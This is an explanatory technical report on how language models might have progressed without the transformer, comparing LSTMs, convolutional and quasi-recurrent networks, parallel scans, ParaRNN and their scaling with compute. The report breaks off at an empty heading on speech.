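# How far language models would have advanced without the transformer

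## The question and the terms it needs

The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto published in June 2017, at first for machine translation. Within a few years it had displaced the recurrent and convolutional networks previously used for language modelling, and it underlies GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama, Gemini and nearly every other large language model since. The computing power used for training also grew enormously over the same years, so the historical record combines the effects of a better network and far more computation. Separating them means imagining a world in which computing power grew just as it did but language models kept recurrent or convolutional backbones with attention, and estimating how far those models would have come. People who disagree about the answer have often imagined different networks in that world, so the definitions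 matter more here than usual.

### What a language model predicts

A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) write the probability of a text as the product of these estimates, one per word. In practice, models predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. For example, after "The dogs near the gate", a good model gives "bark" a fair probability and "barks" a very low one, even though the nearest noun, "gate", is singular.

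Researchers score the model by computing the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average over a long text is the loss. Older papers mostly report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexities are not comparable if they were measured on different texts or with different ways of splitting text into tokens.

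The loss cannot fall to zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate the minimum, called the irreducible loss, at 1.9 nats per token for the web text they used. Other estimates they collect range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Their vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The losses of competing network designs lie between 1.9 and 10.8, and the part of a model's loss above the minimum is called the reducible loss.

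Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual rule of thumb. A model with *N* parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, needs about 2*N* operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes 6*N* per token, and for *D* tokens

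$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The rule leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare positions with one another, which add little to the total unless the text is long relative to the model's width.

### How each network reads the sentence

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries what it has read in a state of fixed size. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the recurrent network that led language modelling until 2017. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out its update in full. Without the "peephole" links that some versions omit, and with *h* for the output, it is

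$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *x*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the network's output at the previous token, and *c*ₜ is the cell state, the long-term memory. The matrices *W* and *R* and the offsets *b* are parameters that training adjusts. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The vector *z*ₜ is new content that could go into memory. The gate *i*ₜ sets how much new content enters memory, the gate *f*ₜ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the gate *o*ₜ sets how much of the memory goes into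 the output.

Suppose that one entry of the cell state represents "the subject is plural" and holds 0.9 after "dogs", though real networks rarely store information this neatly. Three more words follow before the verb. If the forget gate *f* is 0.95 at each of them and nothing new is added to the entry, it holds 0.77 when the network predicts "bark" or "barks". With a forget gate of 0.5, it holds only 0.11. Training has to find parameters that keep the gate open for such information. Every gate depends on *h*ₜ₋₁, so the network must finish processing one word before it can start the next. The state also stays the same size however long the text is.

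A convolutional network computes each position from a window of nearby positions rather than from a running state, and it computes all positions at once. If the window covers a word and the two before it, the first layer at "gate" covers "near the gate" but not "dogs". The second layer combines three such windows, which together reach back to the beginning of the sentence. Dauphin and colleagues built their language model this way, with a simplified gate in each layer. The model can use only a limited number of earlier words, and adding layers increases that number.

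Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. The neural translation systems of 2014 mostly used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length and another to write the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck, so in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) they kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, their system scored every stored vector for relevance, turned the scores into weights that sum to 1, and used the weighted sum of the vectors. For English to French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. It also prevented the sharp drop in quality that the system without attention showed on long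 sentences, even at 50 words and beyond.

The form now in general use comes from the transformer paper itself, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of *Q* is a query, a vector that represents what one position needs. Each row of *K* is a key, which represents what a stored position offers, and the matching row of *V* is the value, the content that the look-up returns. The superscript *T* means that *K* is transposed, so *QK*ᵀ holds a score for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by the square root of *d*ₖ, the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that length. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total to give the weights. In a language model, the stored vectors belong to earlier positions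 in the same text. Suppose the query at "gate" has a scaled score of 2 with "dogs" and 0 with each of the other four words, including itself. Then "dogs" gets 65% of the weight and every other word gets about 9%, without any gate having to stay open for three steps.

A transformer keeps the look-up and drops the recurrent network under it. Each layer has two parts, self-attention and a small feed-forward network. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, and a mask blocks later positions, so "dogs" can draw only on "The" and on itself. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. None of this registers word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add a position vector to each token before the first layer. Their translation model has six layers that process the source text and six that generate the output; language models usually keep only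 the generating half. All five words of the example go through a layer at the same time, and "dogs" is one look-up away from "gate", as it would be even if two hundred words stood between them.

### What the imagined world loses and what it keeps

This report's counterfactual removes only the transformer's stack of layers, which combine self-attention and feed-forward networks without recurrence or convolution. It keeps the older techniques the transformer used. Dauphin and colleagues' 2016 language model had residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks trainable. They trained it on GPUs, the graphics chips that do most machine-learning arithmetic. Adam, the optimizer used in the transformer paper, dates from 2014 and sets the size of each parameter's correction from its recent history. The counterfactual also keeps attention, including forms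 used outside translation. Vaswani and colleagues list earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension and summarization, so a recurrent language model that looks back over its own past states is allowed.

The counterfactual also keeps the actual growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. This assumption is generous, since firms might well have spent less on networks that brought a smaller return.

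The line between transformers and other networks is not sharp. As Vaswani and colleagues point out, the transformer's feed-forward part is equivalent to two convolutions with a window of one position. A convolutional network with self-attention therefore becomes a transformer if its window shrinks to one position. To exclude such networks, the imagined world needs an explicit rule that a network must rely substantially on recurrence or on a window wider than one position. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement, and it is harder to decide for recent designs that mix such layers with self-attention.

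### Three versions of the question

In 2021 the writer Gwern Branwen claimed that without transformers language models would have stalled as small recurrent networks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that nobody can infer this from the historical record, because the answer depends on what other research people would have done. People were already combining attention with LSTMs when the transformer appeared, so Christiano also asked whether Branwen was imagining a world where attention languished after 2014 or one where it was widely used but nobody considered self-attention.

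In the fixed-LSTM version of his question, attention languishes and language models stay plain LSTMs. This version is well defined because the LSTM had more or less settled by then. Greff and colleagues compared eight variants with the standard design in 5,400 training runs and found no significant improvement, though they tested speech, handwriting and music, not text. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) then achieved the best published perplexity on two standard word-level tests with a plain three-layer LSTM, by improving only the training. The fixed-LSTM version is also convenient because Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM as their baseline, with a single layer, no attention and none of the later variants.

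However, it fits the history poorly. In 2015, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* named Bahdanau's system as the only known earlier use of attention in neural translation. Two years later, Vaswani and colleagues called attention an integral part of strong sequence models. Even Merity and colleagues got their best results by adding a neural cache, which is effectively a form of attention because it stores recent states of the LSTM and compares the current one with them. On WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles, the cache cut perplexity from 65.8 to 52.0, a drop in loss of about 0.24 nats.

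The 2017-attention version keeps the recurrent and convolutional models with attention that researchers knew in mid-2017, and gives them the later growth in compute. This matches the wording "recurrent or convolutional backbones with attention". A plain LSTM does not, because it has no attention and leaves out convolutional models, which were competitive with LSTMs at the time. On a benchmark of almost a billion words, with one GPU each and the same output layer, the convolutional model of Dauphin and colleagues reached a perplexity of 38.1, and a comparable LSTM reached 39.8.

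So measurements on plain LSTMs cannot fully answer the question, but they can give an upper bound on the delay from losing the transformer. Researchers who had attention but not the transformer could still use plain LSTMs, so at any given compute their best model would be at least as good as the best plain LSTM. Their delay would therefore be at most as long as if they had only plain LSTMs.

In the continued-research version, people go on improving recurrent and convolutional networks at a normal pace. This seems the most natural reading of "no transformer", since a whole field would be unlikely to stop inventing for nine years because one paper was missing, but it is also the hardest to pin down. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) give an example of such research in *xLSTM*. They name three weaknesses of the LSTM: it struggles to revise what it has stored, its memory is small (which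 hurts most on rare words), and it has to process text in order. Their remedies are a stronger form of gating and, in one of their two new cells, a matrix in place of each single-number memory. That cell also drops the links from the previous output to the gates, which makes its update linear in the state (a linear recurrence) and lets it process a whole sequence in parallel. Other researchers have built hybrids, in which most sequence layers are recurrent or convolutional and the rest use attention.

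Such models are evidence that recurrent networks had room to improve, but weaker evidence about when anyone would have made the improvements without transformers. Pöppel and colleagues say they borrow the latest techniques from modern language models, which are transformers.

### The compute multiple

To compare two networks, we can measure how much less compute the better one needs to reach the same loss. This is more telling than the difference in their losses when both are trained with the same compute, because a gap of 0.2 nats means little to most people. Gundlach and colleagues define the saving as a function of compute. If a transformer with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the loss of the other model with compute *C*, the compute multiple is *f*(*C*). Researchers also call this compute-equivalent gain.

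With invented numbers: an LSTM trains with 10¹⁸ operations, and a transformer reaches the same loss with 5 × 10¹⁶. Then *f*(10¹⁸) = 20. Nothing guarantees that the multiple is still 20 for an LSTM with 10²² operations. The reason lies in how loss falls. In many experiments the reducible loss follows a power law in compute. Write *E* for the irreducible loss, which belongs to the text and so is the same for both networks:

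$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = E + A\,C^{-a}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = E + B\,C^{-b}$$

The constants *A* and *B* set the height of the two curves. The powers −*a* and −*b* are the scaling exponents, and a larger absolute value means faster improvement. Giving the transformer compute *C*/*f*(*C*), setting the two losses equal and solving yields

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the transformer's advantage is the same at every scale. If the transformer's exponent is larger in absolute value, the multiple grows without limit as compute increases. With *a* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.08, which are also invented values, *f* grows as the fourth root of compute. Ten thousand times more compute then makes *f* ten times larger, so the 20 at 10¹⁸ becomes 200 at 10²². Over such a wide range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in *f*.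 Gundlach and colleagues did find different exponents, but they had to extrapolate a long way from small models.

The argument of *f* is the weaker model's compute. In the example, an LSTM needs 10²² operations to match a transformer that used 5 × 10¹⁹, so *f*(10²²) is 200. It is easy to evaluate *f* at the transformer's compute by mistake, which gives about 53 and understates the factor nearly fourfold.

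If an LSTM stopped improving at a loss of 3.0, no amount of compute would bring it to a transformer's loss of 2.8, so no multiple would exist. The claim that recurrent networks plateau is therefore much stronger than the claim that they scale worse, and the two require different evidence.

The multiple counts operations but not time. Two networks can each perform 10¹⁸ operations on the same chips and finish weeks apart if one leaves most of the hardware idle. This is a serious concern for a network that has to finish each word before it starts the next.

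## Whether recurrent networks could have used the same hardware

How much of the hardware a network leaves idle depends on how many of its operations can run at the same time. An LSTM needs the previous output, *h*ₜ₋₁, to compute its gates, but it can do part of that computation in advance. Martin and Cundy (2017) point out in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* that a program can multiply the inputs of all tokens by the matrices *W* in one large operation before the recurrence starts. It cannot multiply *h*ₜ₋₁ by *R* in advance, because *h*ₜ₋₁ does not exist until the network has finished token *t* − 1. This leaves a long series of small multiplications, one per token and layer, each of which has to wait for the one before.

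### Counting the steps

If one layer's work counts as one step, a 24-layer LSTM needs 2,071 steps to process a text of 2,048 tokens. The first layer takes 2,048 steps, one per token. Each later layer can start on token 1 while the layer below it is on token 2, so the last layer finishes 23 steps after the first. A 24-layer transformer needs 24 steps, one per layer.

A convolutional stack also needs 24 steps, but with a window of three tokens it reaches back only 48 tokens. It would need 1,024 layers to connect the last token with the first. If the positions each layer reads are instead twice as far apart as in the layer below, 11 layers are enough.

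Training also needs a backward pass, which computes corrections to the parameters by running through the same chain in reverse. This brings the total to 4,142 steps for the LSTM and 48 for the transformer. The comparison holds only for training, where the whole text is available in advance. When writing new text, a transformer, like an LSTM, has to finish one token before starting the next.

A recurrent network's long chain of steps is slow partly because each step leaves the chip mostly idle when it processes one text at a time. NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second in reduced precision. The four recurrent matrices of an LSTM layer with 1,024 units hold 4.2 million numbers, so one step for one text takes 8.4 million operations, or 0.07 microseconds at full speed. But the chip first has to fetch those numbers from memory, which takes about 9 microseconds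 at two bytes per number and roughly 900 billion bytes a second. The arithmetic units therefore work for less than 1% of the time. A wider layer does not help, because the fetching grows in proportion to the arithmetic. A transformer fetches a matrix once and applies it to all 2,048 tokens.

The usual remedy is to process many texts at once, in a batch. The chip can then use each matrix it fetches for the whole batch. In this example, a batch of about 140 texts would keep the arithmetic units as busy as the memory.

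### Owning compute and using it

A laboratory's usable compute is the peak speed of its chips multiplied by the hours they run and the fraction of that peak its programs reach. Assuming that compute would have grown just as fast without the transformer fixes only the chips and the hours. The fraction could well fall as the laboratory buys more chips.

There is a limit to how large a batch is useful, because each update of the parameters uses the average correction over one batch, and beyond some size a larger batch makes that average hardly more accurate. Suppose the largest useful batch is 2,048 texts. On 15 chips, each chip gets about 137 texts, and the layer in the example keeps its arithmetic units almost fully busy. On 256 chips, each chip gets 8 texts, and its arithmetic units are busy about 6% of the time. A recurrent step takes about 9 microseconds in both cases, because fetching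 the matrices takes that long, so the 241 extra chips don't make the recurrence any faster. A transformer with 8 texts per chip still applies each matrix to 16,384 tokens at once.

The problem was less severe in practice than in this example, because engineers had ways around it. They could keep the recurrent matrices on the chip between steps, if the matrices fit. Martin and Cundy note that this gave high utilization with very small batches once the state had more than 500 entries. A laboratory can also split a layer across several chips, but the chips then have to exchange results at every token.

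### How large recurrent language models had become by 2018

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained LSTMs at Google on the same benchmark of almost a billion words that Dauphin and colleagues used. Their best single model reached a perplexity of 30.0, compared with 51.3 for the best earlier one. It had 1.04 billion parameters, 820 million of them in the output layer because the vocabulary has 793,471 words. Training took three weeks on 32 Tesla K40 GPUs, but perplexity had fallen to 35 after about five days. Their best models were the largest that fit into a GPU's memory.

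They also avoided long chains by limiting each update to 20 words of text. The network carried its state from one stretch to the next, but the corrections never reached back more than 20 words. This did little harm on a benchmark of shuffled single sentences, but it would do more on whole documents, where a network has to learn what to remember over thousands of words.

A year later, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put up to 137 billion parameters between two LSTM layers. They used a mixture of experts, a layer with many small feed-forward networks (the experts) and a gate that chooses a few of them, here four, for each word. On about 100 billion words of news, the best version, with 68 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 28.9, compared with 47.0 for a plain LSTM with nearly the same number of operations per word. The 137-billion-parameter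 version was slightly worse, at 29.2. These two largest models trained on 64 and 128 K40s, respectively.

The parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation training took. The 68-billion-parameter model used only about 9 million multiplications per word, so its training run took roughly 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, excluding the output layer. The three-week run of Jozefowicz and colleagues probably took about ten times as many. That estimate assumes 1.09 trillion operations a second per GPU, the speed Shazeer and colleagues list for a closely related LSTM.

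On the billion-word benchmark, a mixture-of-experts model with 4.4 billion parameters trained for 47 hours on 32 K40 GPUs and reached a perplexity of 28.0 after ten passes through the data. The best earlier LSTM had reached 34.7 after the same number of passes. The design worked on GPUs because the experts were outside the recurrence, so the program could wait until the first LSTM layer had finished and then send every word through the experts in one large batch. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that putting experts inside the LSTM would make a more powerful model, but noted that this would prevent the batching.

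In tests on NVIDIA K40 GPUs, two plain LSTMs trained on batches of about 300,000 words ran at 1.07 and 1.21 trillion operations a second per GPU. These speeds were 25% and 28% of NVIDIA's stated maximum of 4.29 trillion.

The V100 was much faster, and it was less obvious that an LSTM could keep it supplied with work. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) tested this at NVIDIA in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, using a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units that predicted text character by character. Earlier researchers had needed a month for one pass through a similar set of Amazon product reviews. Puri and colleagues made three passes through 40 gigabytes of reviews in four hours on 128 V100s. Their throughput was 109 times that of a single GPU, and 121 times with 8,192 units.

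Their timings allow an estimate of utilization. The smaller model takes up 0.18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it has about 90 million parameters. One GPU processed 256 stretches of 256 characters in 0.81 seconds. At six operations per parameter per character, that is about 44 trillion operations a second, or a third of the chip's peak.

Large batches made training less efficient. On 8 GPUs, with batches of 2,048 stretches of text, the model reached 1.102 bits per character (a measure of loss, so lower is better) after 1.4 passes through the data and 23.7 hours. On 128 GPUs, with batches of 32,768, it reached only 1.132 after three passes and 3.5 hours. The larger run therefore used 448 GPU-hours to the smaller run's 190 and got a worse result, though Puri and colleagues think longer training might have narrowed the gap. With the largest batches, training also diverged when they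 raised the learning rate (the size of each update) by the usual rules. Large batches cause trouble for other networks too, but an LSTM depends on them more because it has no other way to use the chip's full capacity.

Recurrent networks could therefore use GPUs at the scale of 2018. A plain LSTM could run 128 of the best chips at about a third of their peak speed, if the stretches of text were short and there were enough of them. These experiments did not divide a batch over thousands of chips or train on stretches of 2,048 tokens, and language models would have struggled with both in a world in which the LSTM never changed.

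### Taking the matrices out of the recurrence

The other approach was to change the network. Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, computed the gates from the input alone. With a window of two tokens, their layer is

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z^1 x_{t-1} + W_z^2 x_t)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f^1 x_{t-1} + W_f^2 x_t)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o^1 x_{t-1} + W_o^2 x_t)\\
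c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1-f_t)\odot z_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot c_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The first three lines are a convolution, so a GPU can compute them for the whole text at once. Only the fourth line is sequential, and it involves no matrix multiplication. Updating each entry of the memory takes a couple of multiplications and an addition per token, which is very fast even over a long text.

The quasi-recurrent layer's speed-up over NVIDIA's optimized LSTM implementation depended heavily on batch size. For texts of 512 tokens, the layer was 16.9 times faster with a batch of 8 but only 1.3 times faster with a batch of 256. We would expect this if LSTMs are slow because they leave hardware idle, since a large batch already keeps the hardware busy.

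Quality did not seem to decline. On the Penn Treebank, a standard small collection of news text, the quasi-recurrent model had a perplexity of 78.3, compared with 82.0 for an LSTM of similar size. But the treebank is about a thousand times smaller than the billion-word benchmark, and Jozefowicz and colleagues had warned that many ideas that work on small data sets do not help on large ones.

Quasi-recurrent networks also work with attention. In the translation model of Bradbury and colleagues, attention comes after the recurrence in the last layer and its result does not feed back into the memory, so it adds nothing to the chain. Attention that feeds its result into the next step of an LSTM, as in the translation system of Shazeer and colleagues, leaves the whole chain in place. A laboratory in the 2017-attention version could have chosen either design, since the quasi-recurrent network came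 out seven months before the transformer.

Tao Lei and colleagues introduced a close relative, the simple recurrent unit, in *Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017). *FastFusionNet* (2019), which uses the unit for question answering, gives its sequential part as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1-f_t)\odot W x_t$$

with a gate *f*ₜ that depends only on the current input. Lei and colleagues also describe a form in which the gate depends on the previous state, but only entry by entry. Every entry of the state then has its own separate chain, and a GPU can run thousands of chains side by side. These chains are no longer linear, however, and linearity is what makes it possible to shorten them.

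### The parallel scan

For a linear recurrence, a program does not have to go through the tokens in order. Write the update of a single memory entry as

$$h_t = \lambda_t h_{t-1} + x_t$$

where λₜ is the share of the old memory that stays and *x*ₜ now stands for the new content. Two updates in a row give

$$h_t = \lambda_t\lambda_{t-1}\,h_{t-2} + (\lambda_t x_{t-1} + x_t)$$

This has the same form as a single update, with λₜλₜ₋₁ as the share of the memory that stays and λₜ*x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ as the new content. Two numbers can therefore describe the effect of a stretch of text of any length, and neighbouring stretches can be combined before the starting memory is known. Two LSTM steps cannot be summarised this briefly, because the tanh and σ functions act on the state between them.

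Suppose the memory starts at 0 and four tokens have the pairs (λ, *x*) in the second column below. In the first round, each token merges with the token just before it. For token 3, this gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.4 × 4 + 1 = 2.6. In the second round, each token merges with the result two places before it.

| Token | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 2) | (0.9, 2) | (0.9, 2) | 2 |
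| 2 | (0.5, 4) | (0.45, 5) | (0.45, 5) | 5 |
| 3 | (0.4, 1) | (0.2, 2.6) | (0.18, 3) | 3 |
| 4 | (0.5, 3) | (0.2, 3.5) | (0.09, 4.5) | 4.5 |

Going through the tokens in order gives the same memories: 2, then 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5, then 0.4 × 5 + 1 = 3, then 0.5 × 3 + 3 = 4.5. All merges within a round can run at the same time. Each round doubles the distance covered, so 2,048 tokens need 11 rounds instead of 2,048 steps.

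This procedure is the parallel scan. It does more total arithmetic but takes far fewer sequential steps. It also requires each entry of the state to depend only on its own past. If λ were replaced by a full matrix, every merge would multiply two matrices, and for a large state that could take more time than the scan saves.

Martin and Cundy wrote a GPU program for the scan that ran up to about 40 times faster than a serial program for the same recurrence on sequences of 65,536 tokens. A complete two-layer network of simple recurrent units ran 9.2 times faster with the scan than with the serial program at that length and 1.4 times faster at 4,096 tokens, but it ran slower at 256 tokens. So the scan added little at the text lengths of 2017, and most of the gain had already come from taking the matrices out of the recurrence.

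Martin and Cundy also built a modified LSTM whose gates read a linear running summary of the inputs instead of *h*ₜ₋₁. On the task of remembering the first item of a sequence, it learned 6 to 10 times faster than NVIDIA's LSTM program. It also succeeded on a sequence of a million steps, where the ordinary LSTM had not succeeded after several days. The task tests only memory, so these results are weak evidence about language.

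Lei's unit and this scan program appeared in September 2017, three months after the transformer. Strictly, they belong to the continued-research version, but neither relied on the transformer. Martin and Cundy trace the parallel algorithms to work from 1980 and 1990, and linear variants of the LSTM to 2016. It seems very likely that researchers would have combined these algorithms and variants without the transformer.

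### ParaRNN

Until recently, the practical choice seemed to be between a linear recurrence that trains in parallel and a non-linear one that has to run in order. Mamba and other recent linear-recurrence models take the first course. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way to train non-linear recurrent networks in parallel. They work at Apple, and they start by treating the whole sequence as one system of equations. If *f* is the network's update, the states of a text with *T* tokens have to satisfy

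$$h_t - f(h_{t-1}, x_t) = 0 \qquad \text{for } t = 1,\dots,T$$

A program can guess all the states at once and then improve the guess by Newton's method, which replaces a curved function by its tangent and solves the resulting linear problem. The first guess is *f*(0, *x*ₜ), the state that each token would produce with an empty memory. The program then computes the error *r*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) − *h*ₜ at every token and the slope *J*ₜ, which measures how strongly the new state depends on the previous one. The corrections δₜ follow from

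$$\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t$$

The corrections follow a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can compute them. The program adds them to the guess and repeats the procedure until the errors are negligible.

A tiny network shows how quickly this can work. Let *h*ₜ = tanh(0.5 *h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ), with inputs 1, 0 and 1. The true states are 0.762, 0.363 and 0.828. The first guess is 0.762, 0 and 0.762, which fails only the second equation, by 0.363. The slope at the third token is 0.21, so the corrections are 0, 0.363 and 0.21 × 0.363 = 0.076. The new guess is 0.762, 0.363 and 0.838. It is off by 0.01 at the last token, and a second iteration removes that error.

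In general, Newton's method is guaranteed to reach the right answer only after as many iterations as there are tokens, which would make it useless here. In tests by Danieli and colleagues, three iterations were enough for both untrained and trained networks, and text length made very little difference. They warn that this has to be checked for every new type of network. The backward pass is linear, so it needs only one scan. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as a naive program that applies the same network token by token, but this comparison gives little indication of the gain over a well-optimized LSTM program with a large batch.

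They needed another change to make this practical. In a standard LSTM, every entry of the state influences every other entry, so each slope *J*ₜ is a full matrix, and merging full matrices in a scan takes far too much computation. They therefore replaced each recurrent matrix with a list of numbers, one per entry. Each entry now depends on its own past (and, in the LSTM, on its partner in the cell state), and the feed-forward layers mix the entries. They made the same change to the GRU, a simpler gated recurrent network from 2014.

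They then put both cells in the backbone of a recent transformer, replacing all of its attention layers, and added a short convolution and a gated layer from Mamba. The models trained on 138 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each batch had 2,048 sequences spread over 256 GPUs, or 8 per GPU, a batch size at which an ordinary LSTM would leave most of the chip idle.

The table compares these models, which have roughly 7 billion parameters each, to a transformer and to Mamba2, a linear-recurrence model. The last four columns give the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests: answering science questions (ARC-Challenge), choosing the likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) and reasoning about everyday physical situations (PIQA).

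| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 40.0 | 69.8 | 65.2 | 76.7 |
| Altered LSTM | 9.16 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 75.2 |
| Altered GRU | 9.19 | 39.7 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 76.7 |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 34.3 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 75.0 |

The altered LSTM had a lower perplexity than the transformer, by about 0.04 nats of loss, but did worse on two of the four tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each, all the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. At 400 million parameters, the transformer had the lower perplexity, 17.0 compared with 18.4 for the altered LSTM. The recurrent models caught up at around 3 billion parameters. These results are too weak to establish a trend, because each figure comes from a single training run after a small search over training settings, and a better-tuned transformer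 might well have stayed ahead.

At 7 billion parameters, the average training step took 18% longer for the GRU than for the transformer, and 38% longer for the LSTM. These slowdowns are modest compared with the idle hardware in the earlier example.

Keeping the recurrence non-linear also helped on one artificial task. Single-layer versions of both altered cells learned to tell whether a string of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, while Mamba2 and the transformer did little better than chance.

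ParaRNN is good evidence that the sequential bottleneck was always avoidable, because Newton's method and the parallel scan were both available long before 2017. It is much weaker evidence about when anyone would have combined them. Danieli and colleagues first did so in 2023, for other kinds of networks, and most of the structure of their language models comes from transformers and Mamba. None of this would help in the fixed-LSTM version, because the cells that trained so well differ from the 1997 LSTM.

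## How loss falls with compute in LSTMs and in transformers

A network can use its chips fully and still learn little from each operation. The curve of its loss against training compute shows how much it learns. When compute grows several-fold a year, the slope of that curve eventually matters more than its height. In 2017 the best evidence suggested that network design did not affect the slope.

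### A common slope among recurrent networks

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models at Baidu on growing shares of the same data sets. For word-level language modelling, they trained on between 0.1% and 40% of the billion-word benchmark, with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words. For each share, they searched for the model size with the lowest loss on held-out text. They did this for two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a recurrent design that here had five stages of processing between one token and the next.

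For all three designs, the loss fell as a power of the amount of training text. The exponent was −0.0656 and varied by only about 1% between designs. With that exponent, doubling the text lowers the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss takes almost 39,000 times as much text. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones, but they improved just as much with extra text.

The pattern also held in character-level models, where replacing plain gradient descent with the Adam optimizer lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent almost unchanged. In speech recognition, two quite different networks shared an exponent of −0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper, and suggested that researchers could therefore compare designs on small data sets. If this also held for the transformer, its compute multiple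 would be the same at every scale, and a few small experiments would be enough to measure it.

They did not test a transformer, however, and their exponents describe how loss falls with data, which can differ from how it falls with compute. The best model size grew as the 0.69th power of the data for two-layer LSTMs and as the 0.78th power for four-layer ones. If every model makes the same number of passes through its data, training compute (6*ND, where N is model size and D is the amount of data) grows as the 1.69th and 1.78th powers of the data. Loss then falls with compute with exponents of −0.0388 and −0.0369, a slight difference even though the two designs have equal exponents for data. The difference would be larger for a design that needed many more parameters to learn from the same text.

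*Data scaling laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared LSTMs with transformers in translation and found no difference in the data exponent. The same caution applies to this result.

### Early and late tokens

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same collection of web pages, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a sequence as well as the transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well.

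We would expect a network with a fixed-size state to hold most of what matters after ten tokens but not after nine hundred. In transformers, the loss on a token fell as a power of its position in the text, and it fell faster in larger models.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained transformers on stretches of only eight tokens. On the first few tokens, even modest-sized ones beat their largest models trained on 1,024-token stretches, because they could devote all their capacity to short-range patterns. LSTMs may do well on early tokens partly for the same reason, if they make little use of distant text.

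The average gap between the two networks therefore depends on how long the texts are. Most of the LSTM's weakness would not show up on the billion-word benchmark, which consists of shuffled single sentences. The weakness may also grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer learns short-range patterns before longer-range ones. If larger training runs get more of their improvement from distant text, an LSTM will gain less from them than a transformer will. But Kaplan and colleagues compared the two networks by parameter count, so their results do not give a compute multiple.

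### Unequal slopes in speech

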